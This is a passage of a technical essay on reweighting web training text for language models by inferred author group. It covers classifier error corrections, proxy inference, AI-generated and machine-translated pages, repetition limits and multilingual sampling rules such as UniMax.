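The classifier is right for 91.5% of pages and labels 10.5% of them B, close to the true 10%. The total is close only because the 45 pages wrongly labelled B nearly cancel the 40 B pages it missed. A developer who compared the total with a reliable outside figure would therefore not notice that 43% of the pages labelled B are by A.

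The developer then calculates the weights from the labels:

- w_B = 0.30 / 0.105 = 2.86 and w_A = 0.70 / 0.895 = 0.78.
- The 60 pages by B with the right label count as 60 × 2.86 = 171.
- The 40 pages by B that the classifier missed count as 40 × 0.78 = 31.
- B ends with about 203 of 1,000, or 20%.

B's share has risen by only half as much as the developer intended, although it is exactly 30% when measured by the labels. Much of the extra weight has gone to the 45 pages by A that were mislabelled as B, which now count as 129. The 40 pages by B that were mislabelled as A now have a weight of 0.78 instead of 1, so the people who wrote them have less influence than if the developer had left the corpus alone.

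### Correcting the group's share

The labelled share is the sum of the correct and the false labels:

labelled share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

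In the example this is (0.105 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.055 / 0.55 = 0.10, which is B's true share. The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the classifier then assigns the label B at the same rate in both groups, so the expected number of B labels does not depend on B's share.

The correction makes little difference to the weighted corpus. With the true share of 10%, the weights become 3 and 0.78, but the developer still has to apply them to the same labels. B's pages count as 60 × 3 + 40 × 0.78 = 211 out of a new total of 1,011, or 21%.

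A developer who knows the error rates could instead choose weights that bring B's true total to 30%, which in this example are 4.62 for pages labelled B and 0.58 for pages labelled A. However, these weights distort the mix of text within each group. Pages by A that the classifier labels B grow from 5% of A's text to 30%, and pages by B that it labels A shrink from 40% of B's text to 8%.

### Weighting by probability

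Most classifiers can give a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. The developer can then count a page with a 57% probability of being by B as 0.57 of a page by B and 0.43 of a page by A, and average the two weights in those proportions.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that B really wrote 57% of the pages with a score of 57%. Suppose the classifier in the example gives only two scores: 57% (60 / 105) to the pages it would have labelled B, and 4.5% (40 / 895) to the rest. These are calibrated, and they add up to 100 pages by B, so the count needs no correction. The weights are:

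- for a page with the high score, 0.57 × 3 + 0.43 × 0.78 = 2.05
- for a page with the low score, 0.045 × 3 + 0.955 × 0.78 = 0.88

B's pages now count as 60 × 2.05 + 40 × 0.88 = 158, or 16% of the corpus, compared with 20% under yes-or-no labels. Uncertain pages get weights closer to 1, so the corpus changes less, but A's mislabelled pages also gain less and B's missed pages lose less. The developer can also calculate the 16% from the scores, whereas the yes-or-no labels gave a false 30%.

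Scores calibrated on one collection may not be calibrated on another. Suppose the developer calibrated the same classifier on equal numbers of pages by A and B. The two scores would then be 92% and 30%, averaging 36% over the corpus. The developer would conclude that B already has more than its 30% and reduce the weight of B's text. A language model's stated confidence can be even less reliable, as Lee's test showed.

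Even calibrated probabilities can give misleading estimates of how groups differ. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in American lending. Many lenders are not allowed to ask applicants their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses to check for discrimination.

One of their invented examples has two neighbourhoods of 100 people. One group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the other group makes up the rest. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%. Assigning every resident to their neighbourhood's larger group gives rates of 100% and 0%, which turns a gap of 40 percentage points into one of 100. Weighting each resident by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct gap of 40, because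 the lender's decisions depend only on neighbourhood.

When it does not treat them alike, probability weighting is also wrong. Chen and colleagues show that with a very large sample, the error in a group's estimated average is

error = −(average covariance of membership and outcome among people with the same proxy) / (group's share)

When race is estimated as a probability from a proxy such as an address, the gap between groups can look too small. If a lender approves white applicants more often than their Black neighbours, the estimated approval rate for each group moves towards the other's true rate. This happened in a study of about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. Probabilities understated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while yes-or-no labels exaggerated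 them.

The same thing would happen in a corpus audit. Suppose half of B's pages and 10% of A's mention some subject, regardless of the score the classifier gives them. With the calibrated scores above, the developer would estimate 24% for B and 13% for A, a gap of about 12 points instead of the true 40.

Errors of this size also occur with real data. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) used the North Carolina voter file, in which voters report their own race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points, but the most common method of inferring race from names and addresses gave an estimate of 24.1. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a smaller discrepancy in loan applications, where the estimated approval gap was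 1.4 points when race was inferred from names and addresses and 2.3 points when race probabilities were based on images. That comparison is weaker evidence because race is also inferred from the images.

McCartan and colleagues developed a correction that raised their estimate from 24.1 to 48.5 points. It assumes that surname is unrelated to party registration among people of the same race in the same place, so it can use differences between surnames to separate the effect of race from that of location. A developer would struggle to find a substitute for the surname in a text corpus, because a word that indicates the author's group is also part of what the author wrote.

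### Measuring the error rates

All these corrections need either a sensitivity and a specificity or calibrated scores, which the developer can get only from pages whose authors are known. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable error rates may be the largest barrier to using the standard correction. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which other researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

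A developer would have the same difficulty with any group that wrote a small share of the text, because even a small error in the specificity affects nearly the whole corpus. If the developer in the example checked 200 pages by each group and found exactly the true error rates, the 95% confidence interval for B's share would still run from about 5% to 15% by Edwards and colleagues' formula. The right weight for B could then be anything from 2 to 6.

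The checked pages also have to resemble the corpus. The table shows the share the correction would give if the developer measured error rates on other texts, such as tweets, and got the sensitivity right but the false-positive rate wrong.

| False-positive rate on the test texts | Corrected share of B | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.7% | 2.0 |
| 5% (correct for this corpus) | 10% | 3.0 |
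| 8% | 4.8% | 6.2 |
| 11% | −1% | none |

A developer who got a negative share would know that the error rates must be wrong for the corpus, but a share of 4.8% looks plausible, so the developer would probably accept it and give B twice the correct weight.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested many methods for correcting estimated class shares. Most worked reasonably well when only class sizes differed between the training and test data. When the items within each class also differed, most became less accurate, and the adjustments in the most sophisticated methods could make the estimates worse. There is no general way to tell which of these changes has occurred, but both probably have when a classifier trained on tweets is applied to web pages.

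Error rates can also differ within a group. Suppose B consists of two subgroups, younger and older people, who wrote 50 pages each. The classifier finds 90% of the younger authors' pages and 30% of the older authors', which still averages 60%. With the original weights of 2.86 and 0.78, the younger authors' pages count as 132 and the older authors' as 70, so the younger authors now have nearly twice as much weighted text.

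The remedy is to measure the error rates for each subgroup, but the number of rates grows quickly as traits are added. Two sexes, four age brackets and three levels of schooling make 24 subgroups. The classifier can mistake each of them for 23 others, which gives 552 error rates, and each must be estimated from pages whose authors' traits are known.

### Population estimates from Twitter

Despite these problems, weighting by inferred traits has worked in some studies of social media. Wang, Hale and colleagues tried to estimate the population of each region of Europe from its Twitter users in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019). Their program, M3, used each account's username, display name, biography and profile picture to infer the user's gender and age bracket, and whether the account belonged to an organisation. It worked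 in 32 languages.

M3 predicted gender well but age much less well. On profiles in all 32 languages, it had a macro F1 of 0.92 for gender, 0.90 for identifying organisations and 0.43 for four age brackets, where random guessing gave 0.21. The reference labels came from human annotators who looked at the same profiles, so these scores partly measure agreement with other people's guesses. On photographs chosen to test for differences between subgroups, M3 correctly identified the gender of 99.3% of lighter-skinned people and 93.4% of darker-skinned people.

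The researchers applied M3 to 3.2 million users and compared the labels with the 2011 census. They used regression to estimate inclusion probabilities, the chance that a person of a given age and gender is on Twitter. Dividing the number of users in a group by that chance gives an estimate of the group's population. They then predicted each region's population using a model fitted to the other regions. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true population.

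| Information in the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Number of Twitter users only | 88% |
| Users by inferred gender, or by inferred age | about 60% |
| Users by inferred age and gender together | 54% |
| The same, with census counts by age and gender and a logarithmic scale | 33% |
| The same, for regions in a country the model had not seen | 81% |

The fall from 88% to 54% is good evidence that labels can be useful even when many of them are wrong. This is probably partly because the regression can compensate for consistent mistakes. If M3 labels one in three people over 40 as younger in every region, the estimated inclusion probabilities will account for the error. The further fall to 33% is harder to interpret because the researchers could not separate the effect of the extra census data from that of the logarithmic scale. The 81% shows how poorly the corrections transfer to a new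 country. The study tested only head counts, not whether weighted tweets would better represent what people in a region write.

Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, weighted the language itself, which makes their study the closest to reweighting a corpus. They used the tweets of 6.06 million people in 2,041 US counties to predict four health statistics for each county. Programs inferred each user's age, gender, income and education from the tweets. The researchers then multiplied each user's word frequencies by the population weight of the user's group, which they calculated separately for each county.

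The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the official or survey figures.

| Outcome | No weights | Standard weights for age | Standard weights for income | Improved weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from heart disease | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Deaths from suicide | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| People in poor or fair health | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
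| Average | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Standard weights for age and income made the predictions worse on average. Weights for gender made almost no difference, and weights for education helped slightly (0.648 compared with 0.640). Combining all four traits lowered the average to 0.63 or 0.54, depending on the method used to combine them.

Giorgi and colleagues identified two causes. First, the programs that inferred the traits shrank their estimates towards the average of their training data, so the users appeared too much alike. The inferred median age in the average county was 22, whereas national surveys suggested about 29 for Twitter users. Older users therefore looked rarer than they were and got weights that were too high. Second, some counties had only 100 users to divide among as many as eleven brackets, which left few users in each bracket.

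The researchers made three changes:

1. They stretched the inferred traits until the national distribution matched survey figures for Twitter users.
2. They merged neighbouring brackets until each had at least 50 users.
3. They added 10 imaginary users to each county, distributed like its census population.

The third change reduces extreme weights. If one of 100 users is in a bracket that makes up 5% of the county, the weight is 5. With the imaginary users, the bracket's share of the sample becomes (1 + 0.5) / 110 = 1.4%, and the weight falls to 3.7.

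With these changes, weighting by income, or by income and education, improved all four predictions. Giorgi and colleagues report that the share of variation explained rose by 17.8% on average, but most of that comes from life satisfaction, for which the share rose by 53%. For the other three outcomes, it rose by 4% to 9%. These gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best settings using the same four outcomes.

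More accurate labels did not lead to larger gains. The inferred ages correlated at 0.86 with the ages people reported, and the inferred incomes at only 0.41, yet weighting by income helped more. This may be because words associated with income also help predict health, in which case the weights could improve the predictions without making the sample more representative. The researchers found that weighting brought the sample closer to the census on age, income and education, but they measured this with the inferred traits. In the example of 1,000 pages, the same check would show B at 30% when its true share is 20%.

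More recently, *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) successfully used GPT-4o to poll users of X, formerly Twitter, before the 2024 American presidential election. GPT-4o read each user's profile and posts and inferred their traits and how they would vote. Cerina then weighted the answers to match the population, using a statistical model to fill in estimates for small groups. The final poll of 1,054 users correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.).

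That is impressive for such a small sample, although repeating each state's 2020 result would have been right in 45. The model's input also included the 2020 result for the user's state, and the model inferred the votes as well as the traits, so the poll's success does not show how accurate the trait labels were. Cerina had to keep using an older version of GPT-4o because newer versions refused the task too often.

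### Inputs that web pages lack

The Twitter studies had much more information about each author than a web corpus normally contains.

| Information | In the Twitter studies | In a web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Username and display name | A byline on some pages, which text extraction often removes |
| Photograph | Profile picture | None in a text-only corpus |
| Self-description | Biography | An "about" page on some sites |
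| Amount of text | At least 30 posts per person in Giorgi and colleagues' study | Often a single page |
| Location | A county or a small region | Usually a country at best |
| Matching census table | Age and sex for the same region | Available, but usable only if the page has a location and an individual author |

The last two rows matter as much as the clues about identity. Wang and colleagues and Giorgi and colleagues both compared the users in each small area with that area's census, and they could check their results across many areas. A developer who knows only that certain pages come from India can compare their writers only with India's population as a whole.

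A website's audience figures describe its readers, who may differ from the people who write it. In *Predicting Twitter User Demographics using Distant Supervision from Website Traffic Data*, Culotta, Ravi and Cutler (2016) took estimates of visitors' age, gender, income and other traits for 1,066 sites. They trained a program to predict these estimates from the words that each site's Twitter followers used and the other accounts they followed. The predictions correlated with the estimates at 0.77 on average, and the program also classified individual users well. A developer could attach such audience figures directly to every page of a site, but the resulting weights would count text that a games company's adult employees wrote for teenagers as writing by teenagers.

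Wang and colleagues also chose not to infer traits from tweets, because many users in their data had posted too little and labels based on tweets could have biased any later analysis of the same tweets. For most crawled pages, a developer has to use the text being weighted, because it is the main evidence of who wrote it.

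## What correct labels would leave unsolved

Reweighting would still face three problems even if classifiers labelled every page by a single person with that person's true age, sex, schooling, ethnicity and country. Much web text has no single author to label, many people publish nothing, and some groups have written too little to fill their share of the corpus.

### Text without a single human author

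Reweighting text to match a population requires attributing each page to a person. But laws, product pages and committee reports belong to organisations, as do roughly three-quarters of the sites with an "about" page. The developer could label such a page with the traits of the employee who typed it, but the employer decided what it should contain.

Keeping pages written by organisations at a weight of 1 leaves most of the corpus unchanged. If organisations wrote 75% of the text, raising group B's share of the individuals' text from 10% to 30% would raise its share of the whole corpus only from 2.5% to 7.5%.

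A translated page often has an author from a different population, and a program may have translated it. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied sentence pairs that other researchers had matched by meaning in 32 Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020. They merged the pairs into sets of mutual translations, which contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. In the snapshots, 9.4% of unique English sentences and 17.5% of unique French ones had at least one translation. These figures include originals and human translations, so the share of machine-translated text must be lower.

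The evidence for machine translation is indirect. More than half of the sentences in the sets (57.1%) had counterparts in at least two other languages. Sentences that existed in only two languages had an average score of 74.5 from a program that estimates translation quality, compared with 68.3 for those in eight or more, which suggests that software produced most of the lower-scoring group. Sets containing the ten languages with the least text covered 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in smaller languages, though they give no percentage. Their sentence-matching tool is biased towards machine translations, so the collection probably contains too many of them.

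When the researchers searched the web for 100 of the most widely translated sentences on conversation and opinion, most came from low-quality advice articles, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written first in English, probably to earn advertising money. A developer who gave more weight to a small language would therefore partly be giving more weight to translated English advice articles.

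Corpus builders remove some of this text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes version 2 of the HPLT corpus. Its builders deleted pages whose code contained traces of translation software. A classifier then labelled 3.3% of the remaining English documents as machine-translated. The classifier is only moderately accurate, with an overall F1 of 77% across all types of text in the languages used to train it.

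For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), speakers of 23 languages read samples and marked unnatural text, a category that includes obvious machine translation, keyword lists and boilerplate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unnatural text was 0–5% for English and 24–30% for Czech, but one Czech reader marked 34% of texts and another only 1%. The researchers also found that more than half of the documents in up to 25 of the dataset's languages came from biblical websites, so giving those languages more weight would mostly add scripture.

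### AI-generated pages

Language models now write or edit a substantial part of the web. The most careful estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, keeping only pages with at least 500 characters of text. The AI detector Open Pangram scored every page. A second detector, Binoculars, scored only pages containing English, because it had found just 15% of the AI text in a multilingual test.

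The researchers then corrected for both kinds of detector error, using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. They estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited. The table shows the share for each type of page.

| Type of page | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
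| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| On the most central sites, by links | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites, by links | 27.5% |

The least central sites include personal pages, which are among the few pages where a demographic label makes sense. A developer could label an AI-written page with the traits of the person who published it, but raising the page's weight would mainly add more of a language model's style to the corpus.

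Removing the AI pages changes the group shares. English-only pages made up 35.9% of the August crawl, and pages without English made up 37.3%. Without the AI pages, those shares would be about 32% and 41%, by the estimates in the table. The language weights therefore depend on whether the developer counts AI text.

The developer would also have to know which pages to remove. As with group labels, correcting for a detector's errors fixes the total but not the labels on individual pages. Visokay and colleagues mention a short story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing in 2026. The organisers placed it under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it, and the author denies using AI.

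Other estimates differ widely. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) also used Open Pangram, on 490,000 English-language pages. It found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of the pages collected in July 2026 and in 35% of those published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Search Engine Journal reports an estimate by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, that AI mainly wrote 49.9% of new English articles in early 2026.

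New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which includes many years of older writing. Dating pages is difficult, since Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of them. But Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% are both estimates of AI text across all English pages in nearly the same month. It is unclear how much of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues excluded very short pages, counted edited text and corrected for detector errors.

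### Authors who write more than others

Even for pages with one human author, a group weight applies equally to all of the group's text. In the earlier corpus of 900 pages, group B wrote 300 and got a weight of 1.5. Suppose one woman in the group wrote 201 of those pages and 99 other members wrote one each. The weight gives the group its correct share of the corpus, but her pages count as about 302, which is 67% of the group's text and a third of the corpus.

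To count people equally, the developer would have to give each author the same total:

weight for an author's pages = (P_g / A_g) / q_a

As before, P_g is the group's population share. A_g is the group's number of authors in the corpus, and q_a is the author's share of the text. Each of the 100 authors should count as 450 / 100 = 4.5 pages. Each of the prolific author's pages would get a weight of 4.5 / 201 = 0.02, and everyone else's would get 4.5.

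It is hard to say how unequally web text is divided among authors. Visokay and colleagues' figures show that the most central 1% of domains hold about 29% of the pages, averaging about 41 times as many pages per domain as the other 99%. But domains don't correspond neatly to authors, because a blogging platform can host thousands of people and one person can write for many sites. Common Crawl also takes centrality into account when choosing what to collect, so these counts partly reflect its choices.

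Twitter researchers can count people equally because an account name links a person's posts. To do the same on the open web, a developer would have to link each author's texts across sites and pseudonyms. This is more intrusive than assigning a group label, which only places someone in a category with millions of others. Linking someone's posts on a health forum to the blog she writes under her own name could reveal that she wrote them.

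Linking by style would also produce far too many errors. In a corpus of a billion pages, each page could match any of a billion others. If the program wrongly matched one pair in a million, each page would have about 1,000 false matches.

A developer might also doubt that everyone should count equally. If the woman with 201 pages is a doctor who answers medical questions, reducing her to 4.5 pages would lose useful information. But if the developer accepts that she outweighs 99 people in her own group because she wrote more, they need some other reason to object when one group outweighs another.

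### People who publish nothing

Weighting also assumes that people who publish resemble the people in their group who don't. Pollsters make the same assumption about people who don't answer a survey. If s is the share of a group that publishes, the error in the group's average is:

error = (1 − s) × (average among publishers − average among non-publishers)

Suppose 10% of a group publish, and 60% of those who publish support some policy, compared with 20% of those who don't. True support in the group is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. If the published text reflects its writers' views, the corpus will show 60% support in the group, an error of 36 percentage points. Doubling or halving the group's weight changes how much that 60% counts in the corpus, but doesn't bring it any closer to 24%.

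Dividing people into smaller groups can help. If publishers differ from non-publishers only because more of them live in cities, the developer can weight urban and rural people separately. But the developer can't tell from the corpus whether any difference remains, because it contains nothing by people who don't publish.

The number of people offline gives a minimum for the size of the problem. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people, or 24% of the world's population, do not use the internet. The share who do is:

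- 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones
- 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural ones
- 86% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among everyone else
- 79% among men and 74% among women

Even if every internet user published, each user in a low-income country would have to represent about three people, compared with 1.1 in a high-income country. The real ratios must be much higher, because many internet users never write a web page.

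Some groups, such as speakers of a rarely written language, may have no text at all. Q_g is then zero, so the population weight P_g / Q_g is undefined, and no other weight can add text from the group. A pollster can merge an empty cell with a similar one. If a developer does the same with a missing group that makes up 5% of the population and a similar group that makes up 20%, the merged group will have the correct 25% share of the corpus, but all of its text will come from the larger group.

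The developer could ask a language model to write text on the group's behalf, but the model would have to rely on what other people have written about the group. The developer could instead collect new text, for instance by recording and transcribing interviews with people who agree to take part.

### How much information the weighted corpus contains

Giving a small amount of text a large weight makes the whole corpus less informative. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision as the weighted sample:

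effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the earlier corpus of 1,000 pages, raising group B from 10% to 30% took a weight of 3 for B's 100 pages and 0.78 for A's 900:

- The weights add up to 100 × 3 + 900 × 0.78 = 1,000, apart from rounding.
- The squared weights add up to 100 × 9 + 900 × 0.605 = 1,444.
- The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,444 = 692, or about 69% of the original.

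An average from the weighted corpus is therefore about as precise as one from 692 unweighted pages. The formula assumes that the pages are independent and is meant for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to what a language model would learn. Pages from the same site tend to repeat each other, so the true figure is lower.

Counting authors equally can reduce the effective sample size much more. In the example with the prolific author, B's 300 pages keep their full effective size under a group weight, because every page gets the same weight. Counting authors equally gives 201 of the pages a weight of 0.02 and the other 99 a weight of 4.5, which reduces the effective size to 101.

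The loss is also severe for very small groups. The classifier labels 0.07% of the documents in C4 as African American Language. If those labels were right and a developer wanted to raise the share to 12%, each of those documents would get a weight of 0.12 / 0.0007 ≈ 171, and the effective sample size would fall to less than 5% of the original.

### Limits on repeating text

Resampling with that weight would repeat each document in the small variety about 170 times in a corpus of the same length. If the developer kept one copy of every document outside that variety, each document in it would have to appear about 195 times to reach the same share.

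The usual guideline has been about four passes, or epochs, over the same text. It comes from 2023 work by Muennighoff and colleagues. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) summarises that work as finding that up to about four epochs are nearly as valuable as new text. In the 2026 paper's experiments with a fixed amount of text, prediction error was lowest at about 5.3 epochs.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) gives a simple version of the formula behind such estimates. If a text of n tokens is worth n on the first pass, it is worth n × δ on the second, n × δ² on the third, and so on, where δ is a number below 1. However often the developer repeats the text, its total value cannot exceed:

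n / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.95, four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes over new text, which fits the description "nearly as valuable". But 171 passes are worth only 20, and further passes add almost nothing. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the same kind of ceiling in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

Repeating a group's text too many times can make a model worse, not just stop improving it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found that a model's error began to rise when text from a target domain was repeated too many times. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* also cites earlier work in which repeating only part of the training text harmed models, and developers repeat only part of the text when they raise one group's share. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that the number of useful repetitions grows with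 the size of the dataset. A developer therefore has less text to repeat for a small group and can probably repeat it fewer times.

Some results are more favourable to repetition. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text, though 171 passes is about 14 times as many. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly one word after another, benefit more from heavy repetition than standard models do.

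A developer who stopped at four passes, much as developers of multilingual models limit the repetition of small languages, would have two options:

- Keep everything else. The variety's share then rises from 0.07% to 0.28%, far short of 12%.
- Keep the 12% target. The developer then has to shrink the corpus to 2.3% of its original length, which means discarding nearly all the other text.

### Whether loss weights keep their effect

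Weighting the training loss avoids copying text, but Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights can stop working in large neural networks. They trained classifiers with the two classes weighted at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough epochs, most weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports similar results from a small follow-up.

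Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) studied the mathematics behind this result in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The weights lose their influence when the network can separate the training data, meaning it can classify every example correctly. Roughly speaking, once the error on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by 3 or by 256 makes little difference.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large values in the network, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of it. A developer who relied on these methods would find it hard to choose a weight, because the population share would no longer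 determine its effect. A weight of 3 could have a large or small effect depending on the strength of the regularisation.

This problem probably doesn't affect most pretraining. A language model that reads its corpus once or a few times is still in the stage where Byrd and Lipton found that weights matter. It also can't predict every next word correctly, because the preceding text rarely determines what comes next. Its errors therefore stay well above zero, so weighting them still affects what the model learns. This is an inference from experiments on classifiers, so a developer would need to test it by training models with and without the weights and comparing their errors on new text by each group.

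The inference is weakest for the groups that need the largest weights. If the developer weights the loss and also makes many passes over a small group's text, a large model may memorise that text. Its loss on those pages would then be close to zero, so even a weight of 171 would have very little effect.

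## Results of reweighting training text by language

Language is the only inferred label that builders of large corpora routinely use to set weights. They reweight by language because a model trained on web text in its natural proportions learns the smallest languages badly. Reweighting has raised test scores in those languages while slightly lowering them in English. Developers choose the weights to improve test performance rather than to match numbers of speakers, and there is little evidence that the weights change what a model knows or which values it expresses.

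### The sampling rule

Many multilingual models decide how often to draw text from each language with one formula:

p_i = n_i^a / (n_1^a + n_2^a + …)

Here n_i is the amount of text in language i, p_i is that language's share of the training text, and the developer picks the exponent a from 0 to 1. An exponent of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and an exponent of 0 gives every language the same share.

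Suppose language A has 1,000 million words, language B has 10 million, and the developer trains on 1,010 million words in total. With a = 0.3, the formula gives A a share of 1,000^0.3 / (1,000^0.3 + 10^0.3) = 7.94 / (7.94 + 2.00), or about 80%.

| Exponent a | Share of A | Share of B | Passes over A's text | Passes over B's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 0.97 | 3.9 |
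| 0.3 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0.81 | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 50.5 |

Lowering the exponent adds no new text in language B, so B's larger share comes from repeating existing text. Some papers report the "temperature" 1/a instead of the exponent a, so an exponent of 0.3 appears as a temperature of 3.33.

The sampling rule, unlike a population weight, uses only the amount of text in each language, so two languages with equal amounts get equal shares even if one has a hundred times as many speakers.

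### Multilingual BERT, XLM-R and mT5

Multilingual BERT, which Google released in 2018, used an exponent of 0.7 on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. A year later, Facebook's XLM-R covered 100 languages with an exponent of 0.3. Its developers, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, compared several exponents on a smaller model in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). Results were better with higher exponents in English and French and with lower ones in Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 did best overall.

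XLM-R scored 14.6 percentage points higher than multilingual BERT on XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence follows from another. Little of that gain can be credited to the exponent. XLM-R was about three times as large and trained on Common Crawl, which had roughly a hundred times as much text in small languages as Wikipedia did. Its developers also took text from twelve crawls for every other language but only one for English, which changed the proportions before they applied the formula.

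In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) at Google tried exponents of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on 101 languages, and kept 0.3 as a reasonable compromise between large and small languages. They also compared mT5, which trained mostly on languages other than English, with T5, an English-only model trained on the same number of tokens, about a trillion. On English reading comprehension, the smallest mT5 had an F1 of 84.7 and the smallest T5 had 87.2. The gap was only 0.6 points for the largest versions, which scored 95.6 and 96.2.

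### Limiting repetition with UniMax

With an exponent of 0.3, a model that trains on a trillion tokens of mT5's corpus, mC4, reads the smallest languages more than 100 times. The corpus has about 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, proposed dividing the training text as evenly as possible while limiting how often any language repeats. Their method works as follows:

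1. The developer sets a total amount of training text and a maximum number of passes, N.
2. The program takes the languages in order, starting with the one that has the least text.
3. It divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages.
4. If that equal share would need more than N passes over the language's text, the language gets exactly N passes. Otherwise it gets the equal share.

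Suppose three languages have 10, 100 and 1,000 million words, the budget is 300 million words, and N is 1. An equal share would be 100 million, but the smallest language has only 10 million, so it gets 10 million. That leaves 290 million for the other two, or 145 million each. The second language has only 100 million, so it gets 100 million, and the largest gets the remaining 190 million.

Chung and colleagues trained models that differed only in the language mix and in the vocabulary built from that mix. The table shows results on TyDi QA, a reading comprehension test in nine languages. Each score is the average of F1 and the share of answers that match exactly.

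| Model and languages tested | a = 1 | a = 0.3 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters, all nine | 80.1 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| 3.7 billion parameters, all nine | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| 13 billion parameters, all nine | 82.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| 13 billion parameters, English | 79.1 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| 13 billion parameters, Bengali | 83.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |

UniMax cut English from about 48% of the training text to about 1%, and the largest model's English score fell by only one point. This is the best evidence here that a developer can cut a language's share of the training text drastically without ruining the model's performance in that language. The score comes from a reading test, though, and a test of English knowledge might show a larger loss.

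The advantage of UniMax over the older rule is less certain. It is 0.4 points at the largest model size. The researchers also chose the best version of each model for each language using the same questions they used for the reported scores, because the test has no separate set for making that choice. Allowing up to 1, 5 or 10 passes made little difference, with scores of 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8.

The case for a cap is stronger in larger models. With an exponent of 0.3, the 1.2-billion-parameter model showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba in the standard run, meaning its error on new Yoruba text did not start to rise. The 3.7-billion-parameter model overfit a little, and the 13-billion-parameter model overfit a lot. The smallest model also began to overfit when it trained for longer. Models trained with UniMax showed no sign of overfitting.

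### Scaling laws and recent mixes

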